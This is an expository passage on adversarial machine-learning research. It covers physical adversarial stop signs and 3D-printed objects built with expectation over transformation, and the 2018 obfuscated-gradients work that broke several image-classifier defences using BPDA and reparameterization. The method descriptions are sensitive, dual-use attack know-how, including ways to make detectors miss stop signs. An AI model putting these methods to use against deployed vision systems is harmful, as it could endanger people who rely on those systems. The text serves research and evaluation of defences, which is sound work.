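| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| Fast gradient sign | 57% | 29% |
| Iterative attack | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS | 34% | 33% |

The iterative attack more than halved YOLO's detection rate at half a metre and had no visible effect at a metre and a half. But YOLO missed 72% of the unaltered signs at the longer distance, so the attacks had few detections to prevent. On a second set of signs, altered to fool a separate traffic-sign classifier, the fast gradient sign method was more effective at the longer distance. It cut YOLO's detection rate from 67% to 47% at half a metre, and from 30% to 7% at a metre and a half. Lu and colleagues attributed this to the coarser pattern of that perturbation, and concluded that each perturbation works best at a particular distance.

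They also fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO rarely failed on the adversarial signs. It mistook one for a sports ball in two frames but recognised it in all the others, so a car that took a majority vote over frames would still have stopped. Their evidence on angle was a single small experiment, and they acknowledged that their attack on YOLO wasted effort on outputs unrelated to stop signs. They left open whether anyone could make an example that is adversarial under many or most viewing conditions. If not, they wrote, adversarial examples might be a curiosity with little practical impact.

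### From one view to a distribution

Athalye (2017) replied within about a week in *Robust adversarial inputs*, a post for OpenAI, and agreed that ordinary adversarial images are fragile. Inception v3 labelled one altered picture of a cat a desktop computer, but labelled it a tabby cat again when the picture was enlarged by a factor of 1.002. In an image 299 pixels wide, that zoom moves the outermost pixels by about 0.3 of a pixel. The post then showed cat pictures that stayed adversarial when enlarged, rotated, shifted or covered with noise.

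Athalye and Sutskever (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, compared three ways to make a picture of a tabby cat pass for an oil filter at every zoom from 1 to 5. Each had a budget of 0.05, or almost 13 grey levels. Ordinary PGD worked only at a zoom of 1. Running PGD against five fixed zooms at once (1, 2, 3, 4 and 5) produced an image that worked at those five but failed in between. The third method, expectation over transformation (EOT), drew zooms at random from the whole range during the optimisation, and its image worked throughout that range.

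A longer version of the paper under the same title, by Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), gives the method its general form. An ordinary targeted attack looks for the image x′ that maximises log P(yₜ | x′), the log-probability of the target class yₜ. EOT maximises the average of that quantity over a distribution T of transformations t:

maximise E[ log P(yₜ | t(x′)) ] over t drawn from T

subject to E[ d(t(x′), t(x)) ] < ε, with every value of x′ between 0 and 1

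E is the average over T, and d measures distance. The network always receives t(x′), the picture after a transformation such as a random rotation or a change of lighting, rather than x′ itself.

Averaging logarithms favours images that work under every transformation. If two transformations are equally likely, an image that gives the target a probability of 0.99 under one and 0.01 under the other has the same average probability, 0.5, as an image that gives 0.5 under both. But the average logarithm is −2.31 for the first image and −0.69 for the second, so maximising it favours the second. A small increase in probability also raises the average logarithm most under the transformation where the probability is lowest.

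The constraint also differs from the usual one, because it limits the expected distance between the adversarial image and the original after both are transformed. This measures the difference in what the classifier receives, or in what a person looking at the object would see. For a flat image and mild transformations, it is close to the ordinary distance. For the paint on a solid object, it can be very different, because a patch on the underside that appears in few views adds little to the average, however strongly the attacker recolours it. The objective does not depend on which distance is limited, and Athalye and Sutskever's first experiments used the ordinary l-infinity limit.

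A limit on an average over random views has no simple projection step like PGD's. Athalye and colleagues therefore turned the constraint into a penalty, as Carlini and Wagner had done for single images:

maximise E[ log P(yₜ | t(x′)) − λ · ‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖₂ ]

LAB is a way of coding colours in which the Euclidean distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look. The constant λ sets how heavily the attack penalises visible changes, so a larger λ keeps the picture closer to the original. After each step the program only has to clip the pixel values to the valid range.

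### Why sampled gradients give the right direction

The distribution may contain infinitely many transformations, so no program can compute the average exactly. But the gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients, so EOT can estimate that gradient by drawing a few transformations, computing an ordinary gradient for each and taking the mean.

Write ℓ(t(x′)) for the quantity being averaged and F(x′) for its average. With n possible transformations that have probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

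F(x′) = p₁ · ℓ(t₁(x′)) + … + pₙ · ℓ(tₙ(x′))

The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, so

∇F(x′) = p₁ · ∇ℓ(t₁(x′)) + … + pₙ · ∇ℓ(tₙ(x′)) = E[ ∇ℓ(t(x′)) ]

Taking the gradient leaves the probabilities unchanged because they do not depend on the image. If they did, as with a program that chose its crop based on the image, the gradient would need another term for how the probabilities change.

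When the transformations vary continuously, as rotations do, the sum becomes an integral. A derivative is a limit, so the slope of F for one pixel value is

lim ∫ p(t) · [ ℓ(t(x′ + h·e)) − ℓ(t(x′)) ] / h dt, as h goes to 0

where e picks out that pixel value. The shortcut takes the limit inside the integral, where it turns the bracket divided by h into the derivative for one fixed transformation. A standard result, the dominated convergence theorem, permits this under two conditions. For almost every t, ℓ(t(x′)) must have a derivative at x′. And for all small h, the size of the bracket divided by h must stay below some bound g(t) whose own average is finite. A network with bounded slopes, combined with rotations, zooms and changes of brightness, meets the second condition easily.

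The first condition is more delicate. Many networks have kinks, points where the slope changes abruptly although the value does not jump. An image seldom lands exactly on one, and *Subgradient sampling for nonsmooth nonconvex minimization* (2022) extends the exchange to a broad class of such functions by using a generalised gradient. Jumps are a real obstacle. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019), a survey, rules out this kind of estimate for discontinuous functions, and Khajwal, Ong and Wagner (2023), in *Fast and Correct Gradient-Based Optimisation for Probabilistic Programming via Smoothing*, give a small example of the failure:

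f(θ, s) = −½θ² + (0 if s + θ < 0, otherwise 1)

Here s follows the standard normal distribution, and the aim is to find the θ that maximises the average of f. For any fixed s, the slope of f is −θ, because the jump is flat on both sides. At θ = 0 every sampled gradient is therefore zero and the optimiser stops. But raising θ makes the value 1 more likely, so the slope of the average at θ = 0 is actually 0.40, the height of the bell curve at its centre. The best θ is about 0.37.

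Rounding produces the same failure in images. Suppose a program adds random noise, spread evenly between −½ and ½ of a grey level, and then rounds. A pixel value of 120.3 becomes 120 in 70% of cases and 121 in 30%, which averages 120.3, so the average rises exactly as fast as the input and has a slope of 1. But each individual draw has a slope of 0, so averaging the slopes of more draws still gives 0. The straight-through estimator replaces each 0 with a 1, which is exactly right for this step. Jumps between transformations, such as a random choice between two crops, do not cause this failure. Each crop is a smooth function of the pixel values, which is enough for the average of the gradients to equal the gradient of the average.

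### A pixel with two gradients

Suppose two transformations are equally likely and give gradients of +3 and −1 for one pixel value. The mean is +1, so raising the value helps the attack on average. A program that draws only one transformation at each step gets −1 half the time and lowers the value. If it moves in proportion to the gradient, these mistakes slow the attack but do not stop it, because the average movement is still +1 per step.

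If the program uses only the sign of the gradient, as PGD usually does, a single draw is equally likely to move the value up or down by one unit, so on average the value does not change. The program has to average the gradients from several draws before taking the sign. With ten draws per step, the mean has the wrong sign only about 5% of the time.

One step of EOT therefore goes as follows:

1. Draw several transformations at random from the distribution.
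2. Apply each one to the current image and run the classifier on the result.
3. Backpropagate each result through the classifier and then through the transformation, to get a gradient for the original pixel values.
4. Average these gradients and change the image in that direction.
5. Return the image to the permitted range, then start again with new draws.

Athalye's *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples* works through code for making Inception v3 label a picture of a cat as guacamole. Ordinary PGD, with a budget of two grey levels and 100 steps, produced an image that the model labelled guacamole until Athalye rotated it by 22.5 degrees. The EOT version sampled ten rotations of up to 45 degrees in either direction at each step. It ran for 300 steps with a budget of eight grey levels, and the model still labelled its image guacamole after the same rotation. EOT took 3,000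 gradient computations instead of 100, and its larger budget means the comparison does not isolate the effect of averaging over rotations.

The loss in this example fell from 0.080 at step 50 to 0.0035 at step 200, rose to 0.0066 at step 250 and ended at 0.0023. The rise does not necessarily mean that the image got worse, because each loss is calculated from ten new rotations and some sets are harder than others. Drawing new rotations also prevents the result that Athalye and Sutskever had with five fixed zooms, where the image fitted only those five views.

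### Painting a solid object

Turning a solid object, unlike rotating a flat photograph, hides parts of its surface, reveals others, and changes the apparent shape of everything on it through perspective. Athalye and colleagues handled this by treating the whole rendering process as the transformation. The attacker controls the texture x (the colour pattern on the object's surface), and t(x) is a computer-generated picture of the object in a random pose.

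Backpropagating through a complete graphics program would be difficult. But once the pose and the lighting are fixed, every pixel on the screen is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant, so

t(x) = Mx + b

The matrix M records which texture pixels appear where on the screen, and b contains the background. Athalye and colleagues modified an existing renderer to report the texture coordinates behind each screen pixel, built M and b from these, and differentiated the formula. If g is the classifier's gradient with respect to the screen pixels, the gradient with respect to the texture is Mᵀg, which sends each screen pixel's gradient back to the texture pixels it came from, using the same weights as in M.

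In a small example, a texture has two pixels with values 0.2 and 0.6, and the screen has three pixels. The first screen pixel shows the first texture pixel (0.2), the second shows an equal mixture of both texture pixels (0.4), and the third shows the background (0.8). If the classifier's gradients for these screen pixels are +2, −1 and +5, the gradient is 2 − 0.5 = +1.5 for the first texture pixel and −0.5 for the second. The +5 has no effect because the attacker cannot change the background.

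Every new pose needs a new M and b, and calculating them takes a lot of computation. Athalye and colleagues averaged over batches of 40 poses and reused up to 32 of them at the next step.

To make an object that works in front of a real camera, they also had to allow for lighting, camera noise and the printer. Their 3D printer reproduced colours inaccurately, and the errors differed from one print to the next. They could not correct these errors in advance, so they added random colour errors to the distribution. The appendix to the final paper lists the range from which the program drew each setting, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1.

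| What varies | Flat images | Printed objects |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Scaled by 0.9 to 1.4 | Camera distance of 2.5 to 3.0 |
| Rotation | 22.5° either way | Any |
| Position | Anywhere within the frame | Shifted by up to 0.05 |
| Brightness, added | −0.05 to 0.05 | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| Brightness, multiplied | Not varied | 0.5 to 2.0 |
| Each colour, added | Not varied | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| Each colour, multiplied | Not varied | 0.7 to 1.3 |
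| Noise (standard deviation) | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 |

The allowance for colour is wide. If the program multiplies before it adds, a red value of 0.5 can become anything from 0.2 to 0.8 before the lighting changes are applied.

### The turtle and the baseball

Athalye and colleagues measured success by adversariality, the probability that the classifier returns the target class under a transformation drawn at random from the distribution. This is stricter than measuring the error rate, because a wrong label other than the target is not a success. They ran all their tests on Inception v3 with full access to its gradients, and chose the target classes at random.

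| Test | Views of each example | Target class | Correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 flat images | 1,000 random transformations | 96.4% | 0.9% |
| 200 textures on 3D models | 100 random poses | 83.4% | 1.1% |
| Printed turtle, target rifle | 100 photographs | 82% | 2% |
| Printed baseball, target espresso | 100 photographs | 59% | 10% |

The flat images were the first 1,000 in the ImageNet validation set. Under the same transformations, the classifier labelled the unaltered versions correctly 70.0% of the time and almost never assigned them the target label. According to an earlier version of the paper, even the least successful of the 1,000 adversarial images was classified as its target under 80.1% of the transformations.

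Results varied more for the rendered objects than for the flat images, with a standard deviation of 21.7 percentage points compared with 4.4. Athalye and colleagues took ten models, including a barrel, a dog, a sofa and a taxi, and gave each 20 targets. Most of the spread came from a minority of textures that did badly. The team tried only four values of λ for each texture, so more tuning might have improved some of these.

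For the physical test they printed one turtle and one baseball. Inception v3 had recognised unaltered prints of both every time. When it did not give an altered print the target label, it usually chose a related label instead of the correct one. The turtle's most common labels after rifle, its target, were revolver, holster and assault rifle, and the baseball often became coffee or a bakery. Inception v3 mislabelled the altered turtle in 98 of 100 photographs and the altered baseball in 90 of 100.

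*Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017), the announcement by LabSix, the group behind the work, said that the classifier took a turtle for a rifle and a baseball for an espresso from every angle. The paper's counts are 82% for the turtle and 59% for the baseball. Those percentages also depend on the choice of viewpoints. The photographers walked around the objects and moved them up and down, and the paper does not call the resulting viewpoints random. Two objects, each printed for one target, prove that such objects can exist but are weak evidence of how often an attempt would succeed.

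### How wide the distribution can be

One image has to work under every transformation in the distribution, so a wider distribution generally requires a larger perturbation. Athalye and colleagues report that surviving rotations of up to 30 degrees takes a smaller perturbation than surviving rotation, shifting and rescaling together, and that solid objects generally need larger perturbations than flat pictures. Some of their results are indistinguishable from the originals, while others have visible marks. No image can survive a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value. Like any attack, EOT also fails if the perturbation budget is too small.

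An attacker who wants a subtle change therefore has a reason to keep the distribution narrow, but EOT gives no guarantee outside it. The distribution used for the printed objects was, according to the paper, a crude approximation of real rendering and photography. It still worked in very different lighting, probably because its ranges for light and colour were so wide. Its range for distance was narrow. The farthest camera position was only 1.2 times as far away as the nearest, whereas Lu and colleagues had photographed their signs at distances that differed by a factor of three. Athalye and Sutskever had covered zooms from 1 to 5, but with a flat picture. The turtle is thus much better evidence against the doubts about angle than against those about distance.

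If the transformation comes from a defence, such as a program that crops or rescales every input at random, its distribution is known, so the attacker can copy it into EOT exactly instead of guessing. This is why EOT later became a standard tool against randomised defences.

### Back to the stop sign

The sceptics did not consider the matter settled, because a detector is harder to fool than a classifier. It has to find the sign first, and the box it draws around the sign varies in size and position. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (October 2017) examined signs that Evtimov and colleagues had made to fool a classifier, which received pictures already cropped to the sign. Two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, still recognised the signs in full scenes. The paper argued that to fool a detector, a pattern would have to survive changes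 of scale, angle, lighting and box position all at once, and that there was no evidence that such patterns existed.

Two months later, three of the four researchers who had written that there was no need to worry published adversarial examples of their own in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). They filmed stop signs from an approaching camera and took five frames from each of 12 videos. They marked the corners of the sign in every frame by hand so that they could project one pattern into all 60. They then adjusted the pattern to lower the average stop-sign score that Faster R-CNN gave across the frames. At each step, they mapped the gradients from all the frames back to the pattern, averaged them and moved every value in the pattern by one grey level according to the sign of the average. This is close to EOT, but with a fixed set of real views instead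 of random simulated ones.

A tiny change could hide the sign in a single picture, but a pattern that worked across views had to alter the sign drastically. Penalising distance from the original changed the pattern's appearance but did not make the alteration small. Lu and colleagues made three such patterns, which all fooled the detector reliably when digitally inserted into new videos. They then printed the patterns, stuck them on a real sign and drove past. Two of them only occasionally fooled Faster R-CNN. The third and most extreme did better, although the team suspected that poor contrast with a tree behind the sign had contributed.

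Others soon had stronger results with openly visible changes. *ShapeShifter* (2018) fooled Faster R-CNN with physical stop signs whose alterations a person would probably notice but not be misled by. The posters and stickers in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) made a detector ignore a stop sign at varying distances, positions and angles. The need for large changes persisted because the camera has to be able to pick up the perturbation, according to *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), a survey of the following years.

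## Obfuscated gradients and the attacks of 2018

Cropping or resizing a picture can undo an adversarial perturbation, so by the end of 2017 several groups had built defences that altered every picture before classifying it. Others had changed the network itself. Many reported that their defences withstood iterative gradient attacks, by then the standard test. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine papers that the machine-learning conference ICLR had accepted for 2018. The apparent robustness in seven of them came from gradients that an attacker could not use. New attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly.

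In gradient masking, adversarial examples exist but following the gradient does not lead to them. This can happen by accident during training, for example when a network's weights settle so that the gradient points the wrong way. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that results from a defence's design, and they found three causes.

### Shattered, stochastic and vanishing gradients

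A shattered gradient is missing or wrong. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 10. If a pixel starts at 120, the rounded value stays at 120 until the attacker raises the original to 125, when it jumps to 130. The gradient is zero between jumps, even though an attacker allowed to change each pixel by eight grey levels can reach this one. Numerical errors can also shatter a gradient, as can a differentiable calculation whose local slope is a poor guide to how the output changes over longer distances.

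Stochastic gradients come from random choices at test time. Suppose a defence randomly mirrors half of all pictures. Raising one pixel value may then increase the loss in the ordinary picture but lower it in the mirrored one, so a gradient computed from a single random choice can point the wrong way.

Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defence runs a long loop before classifying the picture, with each round's output used as the next round's input. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes of all the rounds together. If each of 100 rounds has a slope of 0.9, the product is about 0.00003, and if each has a slope of 1.1, it is about 13,800. The attacker gets a gradient that is either close to zero or too large and unstable to follow.

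### Replacing only the backward pass

Many of the defences that shatter gradients put a preprocessor g in front of an ordinary classifier f, so that the prediction is f(g(x)). The preprocessor is supposed to remove the perturbation and leave the picture otherwise intact, which means that g(x) is close to x. A function whose output is close to its input behaves roughly like the identity, and the identity has a slope of 1. The attacker can therefore use

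∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, computed at the point g(x)

Each step of the attack runs the real preprocessor on the current image, runs the classifier on the result, and backpropagates through the classifier only. It then applies the gradient to the unprocessed image as if the preprocessor were absent. This is the straight-through estimator applied to a whole preprocessor instead of to rounding alone.

The general method, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), works for any layer without a useful derivative, anywhere in the network. The attacker finds a smooth function that roughly matches the layer, then uses the real layer in the forward pass and the smooth function's derivative in the backward pass. This makes the gradient slightly wrong at each step, so the attack often needs more steps than usual.

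The attack can go wrong if it uses the smooth function in both directions and targets the resulting copy of the model, although this would be simpler. With the rounding defence above, suppose the classifier's loss is 0.2 when it receives a value of 120, rises to a peak of 2.0 at 123, drops to 0.4 at 126 and climbs again to 1.5 at 130. The label changes when the loss exceeds 0.7. The attacker starts at 120, moves one grey level at a time and may go no higher than 128.

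| Forward pass | Backward pass | Pixel value at the end | Value the classifier receives | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real rounding | Real rounding | 120 | 120 | 0.2 |
| Identity | Identity | 123 | 120 | 0.2 |
| Real rounding | Identity | 128 | 130 | 1.5 |

With real rounding in both directions, the slope is zero, so the value never moves. With the identity in both, the attack climbs to the peak at 123 and stays there, but the deployed defence rounds 123 back to 120. Only the combination in the last row works, because the classifier's slope at 120 is positive and the attack keeps raising the pixel value until it rounds to 130. Athalye and colleagues saw the same difference in practice. Using the substitute in both directions was completely ineffective against one of the nine defences, PixelDefend, and many times less effective than BPDA against another, thermometer encoding.

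For random defences, they used expectation over transformation (EOT), which combines easily with BPDA. For each random draw, the program runs the real defence on the forward pass and the substitute on the backward pass, and then it averages the gradients across draws.

### Searching only among images the defence leaves alone

Reparameterization avoids differentiating through a long loop. It suits purification, in which a defence passes the picture through a generative model or a compressor before classifying it. The attacker looks for a differentiable function h whose outputs the purifier g does not change:

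g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z

The attack then searches over z instead of pixel values x, and submits x = h(z). The prediction f(g(h(z))) equals f(h(z)), so the gradient passes through h and f only once and never through the loop.

For example, suppose a purifier moves any point in a plane onto a circle of radius 1 in 100 small steps. The function h(z) = (cos z, sin z) gives exactly the points on that circle. The classifier returns "cat" if the first coordinate is above 0.5, and the original point is at an angle of 50 degrees, where that coordinate is 0.64. Increasing the angle to 61 degrees lowers the coordinate to 0.48 and changes the label. The purifier doesn't undo this change, because the new point is already on the circle.

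### Nine papers from one conference

Athalye and colleagues selected the ICLR 2018 papers that claimed robustness against a white-box attacker without proving it mathematically. They excluded two certified defences and one presented as secure only against black-box attacks. They included a paper on detecting adversarial examples, although its authors had told them the method was not intended as a defence.

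They attacked each defence on a data set and perturbation budget for which its designers had claimed robustness, with 100 to 10,000 steps of gradient descent. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, any wrong label counted as a success. On ImageNet, they took 1,000 random images and chose a random target label for each, because an untargeted attack could succeed just by making the model mistake one breed of dog for another.

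In the table, 8 levels stands for an l-infinity budget of 0.031 and 4 levels for 0.015.

| Defence | Data set and budget | Accuracy in the original paper | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10, 8 levels | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8 levels | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet, l2, 1% of the image's length | Over 60% | 0% |
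| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10, 4 levels | Not proposed as a defence | 2% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10, 8 levels | Tested with one-step attacks only | 0%, corrected to 0.1% in 2020 |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 8 levels | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8 levels | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST, l2, length of about 4 | 70% to over 95%, with no limit on the change | 55% |
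| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8 levels | 46% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 4 levels | 16% | 15% |

The comparison is stricter in some rows than in others, since some of the original papers used different budgets or weaker attackers. It also favours the attackers, because a defender has to withstand every method and an attacker needs only one that works.

### Thermometer encoding

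Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed adversarial examples to the nearly linear behaviour of neural networks. Thermometer encoding is meant to break that linearity by replacing each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones. With ten levels, position k is 1 if the value exceeds k/10, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slightly higher value gives the same code, so the gradient with respect to the pixel is zero. The researchers who proposed the defence therefore wrote their own attack for such codes, which reduced accuracy to 50%.

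Athalye and colleagues replaced the steps with ramps. For a pixel value x, position k of the substitute is

min(max(x − k/10, 0), 1)

For 0.66 this gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and then four zeros. Rounding each number up recovers the original code. (The paper prints a floor function here, but rounding 0.56 down would give 0 instead of 1.) The attack feeds the real code to the network and uses the ramps in the backward pass, so the first six positions pass their gradients to the pixel with a slope of 1. It reduced accuracy to 1% at four grey levels and 0% at eight, which is no better than without the encoding.

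The version with adversarial training kept some robustness, but less than adversarial training gives by itself. It had been trained on examples from the original paper's own attack. Athalye and colleagues reproduced the reported 80% accuracy under that attack, then used BPDA to reduce it to 30%. The network had learned to resist an attack that was too weak. The original paper already contained a clue, since adversarial images computed on a different network had cut accuracy to 67%, lower than the white-box attack had, even though a white-box attack should be stronger.

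### Five input transformations

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tested five ways of cleaning a picture on ImageNet:

- Cropping and rescaling takes 30 random crops of 90 by 90 pixels, enlarges them and averages the predictions.
- Bit-depth reduction keeps only three bits of each pixel value.
- JPEG compression saves the picture at quality 75 and decodes it again.
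- Total variance minimisation drops half of the pixel values at random and reconstructs the smoothest picture that fits the rest.
- Image quilting rebuilds the picture from patches of 5 by 5 pixels, taken from a database of a million patches of unaltered photographs.

They argued that a strong defence of this type should be random and impossible to differentiate. An attacker can backpropagate through a simple filter, but quilting requires choosing a patch from a database, and that choice has no derivative. In the supporting tests, the attacker knew the network's weights but not that the defender was transforming the input. The best defences stopped about 60% of the attacks in that setting, and about 90% when the attacker also had to work from a different network.

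Athalye and colleagues gave their attacker full knowledge of the transformations. They used EOT against cropping, BPDA with the identity function against bit-depth reduction and JPEG, and both methods together against the other two transformations. Every targeted attack succeeded, and accuracy fell to 0% at the smallest perturbation budget that Guo and colleagues had considered.

The new attack used more information than Guo and colleagues had given the attacker in their own tests, but it did test what they expected of their defence. They had set out to build defences that remain effective when the attacker has information about them, and they expected theirs to be hard to attack even for someone who knew both the network and the transformation. Athalye and colleagues accept that quilting may be stronger if the attacker lacks some details of the process. They think a defender may keep some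 things secret, but that a convincing evaluation should at least let the attacker know the network's architecture and the training method, and submit queries.

Guo and colleagues considered secret randomness particularly important, because the attacker has to find one perturbation that works for a whole distribution of pictures. This is harder than fooling a network on one fixed picture, but the white-box attacker of 2018 succeeded without knowing the random draws, using a perturbation with 1% of the picture's length.

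### A detector based on distances to neighbours

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) describes how an image's nearest neighbours are spread around it. If r₁ to rₖ are the distances to the k nearest neighbours in a batch of unaltered images, the estimate is

LID = −1 / (average of log(rᵢ/rₖ))

Distances of 1, 2 and 4 give an LID of 1.4, while distances of 3, 3.5 and 4 give 7.1, so the value is high when the neighbours are all about equally far away. The paper reported higher values for adversarial images than for ordinary ones. Its detector was trained on the values from every layer of the network. The paper also tested an attack that tried to evade the detector by adding the LID score to the attack's loss, but it never succeeded.

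The calculation has a derivative, but it is of little help because it is based on the current nearest neighbours, which change as the attacked image moves. Athalye and colleagues ignored the detector rather than try to repair the gradient, and computed adversarial examples that the classifier got wrong with high confidence. Classification accuracy fell to 2%, and the detector passed 97% of these images as harmless, compared with 98% of unaltered ones.

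### Stochastic activation pruning and a flawed replication

Stochastic activation pruning makes random choices inside the network. In each layer, the program draws neurons at random, with replacement, and sets to zero all those it has not drawn. A neuron's chance p in each draw is proportional to the size of its activation. After r draws, the probability that the neuron survives is

q = 1 − (1 − p)ʳ

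The program divides each surviving activation by q, its probability of surviving, to make up for the missing ones. In a layer of 100 neurons with 100 draws, an average neuron has a chance p = 0.01 of being picked on each draw and survives 63% of the time. A weak neuron with p = 0.0001 survives 1% of the time, and when it does, the program multiplies its activation by about 100.

The defence's original evaluation used a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients, each computed with fresh random draws, at every step of an iterative attack. They also had to fix the numerical instability caused by dividing by numbers close to zero. Accuracy fell to 9% at four grey levels and 0% at eight.

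However, they had attacked an inaccurate copy of the defence. In *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, Dhillon and Carlini (2020) explain that the original method averages its predictions over many runs, a step Carlini left out when he rewrote the method for the 2018 paper. Without it, he had to double the number of draws to reach the published accuracy of about 83% on unaltered images. With 200 draws instead of 100, the average neuron in the example above survives 87% of the time, so the copy was much less random than the original.

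On the correct version, fewer than half of the ten-gradient attack's targeted attempts succeeded, even after more than 10,000 steps. Adversarial images computed on the same network without pruning succeeded 70% of the time. That led Dhillon and Carlini to use BPDA in a new way. They kept the pruning in the forward pass and left it out of the backward pass, and accuracy fell to 0.1%. This probably worked better than averaging the true gradients because the large multipliers on rarely surviving neurons must make those gradients vary a great deal from draw to draw.

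The 2018 verdict was therefore right, although the evidence given for it was wrong. The mistake was discovered only because both groups had published their code. Dhillon and Carlini also warn against using BPDA to solve every difficulty, since its gradient is known to be wrong and often makes an attack worse unless the attacker chooses the substitute very carefully.

### Random resizing and padding

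In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017), Xie, Zhang and colleagues enlarge each picture of 299 by 299 pixels to a random size below 331 and place it at a random position in a black frame of 331 by 331. This gives 12,528 possible combinations of size and position. The method needs no retraining and lowered Inception v3's accuracy by only 2.7 percentage points on pictures it had previously classified correctly. Combined with an adversarially trained network, it took second place in the defence track of the contest described in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), scoring 0.924, compared with 0.773 for the adversarially trained network alone.

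The strongest attacker Xie and colleagues considered optimised each image against 21 fixed patterns at once. The results for Inception v3 were as follows.

| Attack on 21 patterns | Accuracy on those patterns | Accuracy on random patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, 10 grey levels | 30.4% | 32.8% |
| Carlini–Wagner, l2 | 0.6% | 62.9% |
| DeepFool | 0.6% | 81.3% |

This one-step attack did almost as well on random patterns as on the fixed ones, so we can learn little about the randomisation from the 32.8% figure. The defence appeared strong in the other two rows, where images that worked on nearly all the fixed patterns failed on most of the random ones. The result was similar in an experiment with only four possible positions, where the model was still 70.2% accurate at the fourth position on Carlini–Wagner images computed for the other three.

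Xie and colleagues wrote that attacking all 12,528 patterns at once was computationally impossible and might not even converge. EOT does not need all of them, because it draws new patterns at each step, which keeps the image from being fitted to a fixed set. Athalye and colleagues changed each pixel value by at most eight grey levels, reached every target label and reduced accuracy to 0%. The result holds even if an attack counts as successful only when the classifier is wrong in all ten of ten runs.

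They also argue that making an attack slower is not a defence in itself. If computing an adversarial image takes ten seconds for one model and one second for another, the first model is not more robust. This argument would not apply if the attack needed more computation than any attacker could manage. Xie and colleagues relied on the amount of computation needed to try every pattern, but a random sample of patterns was sufficient.

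### PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

Two of the nine papers proposed purification, on the theory that adversarial images are improbable and that a generative model can replace them with probable ones. PixelDefend uses a PixelCNN, a network that estimates the probability of each pixel value given the pixels before it. PixelDefend adjusts the image one value at a time to find a more probable image close to the input, then passes the result to the classifier. The PixelDefend paper ruled out a direct attack, arguing that backpropagating through so many steps would take too much computation and that the gradient would vanish.

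BPDA makes it unnecessary to backpropagate through the purifier. Athalye and colleagues ran PixelDefend on the forward pass and used an approximation on the backward pass, which lowered the accuracy of an ordinary classifier from the reported 46% to 9%. An adversarially trained network was no more robust with PixelDefend in front of it than without it.

Defense-GAN uses a generator G, a network trained to turn a list of random numbers z into a realistic picture. To classify an image x, the program uses gradient descent to search for the z whose picture G(z) is closest to x, then classifies G(z) instead. The paper that introduced Defense-GAN reports an attack that differentiates through this search. The attack could change an image by any amount, yet it fooled the weakest version on only 30% of images and the strongest on under 5%. An attack with no limit on the change should always succeed,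 so this one was failing, probably because the gradient had broken down.

Reparameterization seems made for this case, with the generator as h. The attack minimises

‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z))

where ℓ is a loss that falls as the classifier's mistake becomes more certain, and c sets its weight. It starts from the z whose picture is closest to the original. In under a minute per image, Athalye and colleagues found adversarial digits among the generator's own outputs for every image they tried. The average change had an l2 length of about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for the same classifier without a defence. Generated pictures can thus be adversarial too, and a purifier that always found the closest one would return these digits unchanged.

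The actual Defense-GAN does not always find it. Its search is approximate, so it shifts the adversarial digits slightly. The condition g(h(z)) = h(z) then no longer holds, and the shift is enough to restore the correct label. BPDA worked on 45% of images and left 55% accuracy, so the paper counts this defence as only partly broken. The changes were not small, since a length of 4 spread evenly over the 784 pixels of a digit is about 36 grey levels per pixel.

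Reparameterization therefore defeated an idealised Defense-GAN, while BPDA weakened both purifiers as published. Like any measured robust accuracy, the 55% is an upper bound on the true value, and the model's designers had not intended the inexact search that protected it as a defence. Later purifiers based on diffusion models raised the same problem of a long loop on a much larger scale.

### Why adversarial training survived

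The two papers on adversarial training were the only ones whose claimed robustness Athalye and colleagues could not reduce. An adversarially trained network has no rounding step, random choice or long loop in front of it. Its gradients lead to adversarial examples on more than half of the CIFAR-10 test images, as the original paper had reported. The network is robust on the others because it has already trained on examples from a strong iterative attack, so another attack of the same kind finds few new weaknesses.

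The strength of the training attack greatly affects robustness. Cascade adversarial training computes iterative examples on one network and trains a second network on these and on one-step examples, which take less computation. It kept 15% accuracy at a budget of four grey levels, compared with over 70% for the method of Mądry and colleagues.

Attacks have improved since, but the result has changed little. RobustBench lists the 2017 method at 44.04% under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255, three points below the 2018 figure. Athalye and colleagues cautioned that adversarial training was then hard to carry out on ImageNet, and that a network trained against l-infinity attacks has only limited robustness when the attacker's budget is measured by another distance.

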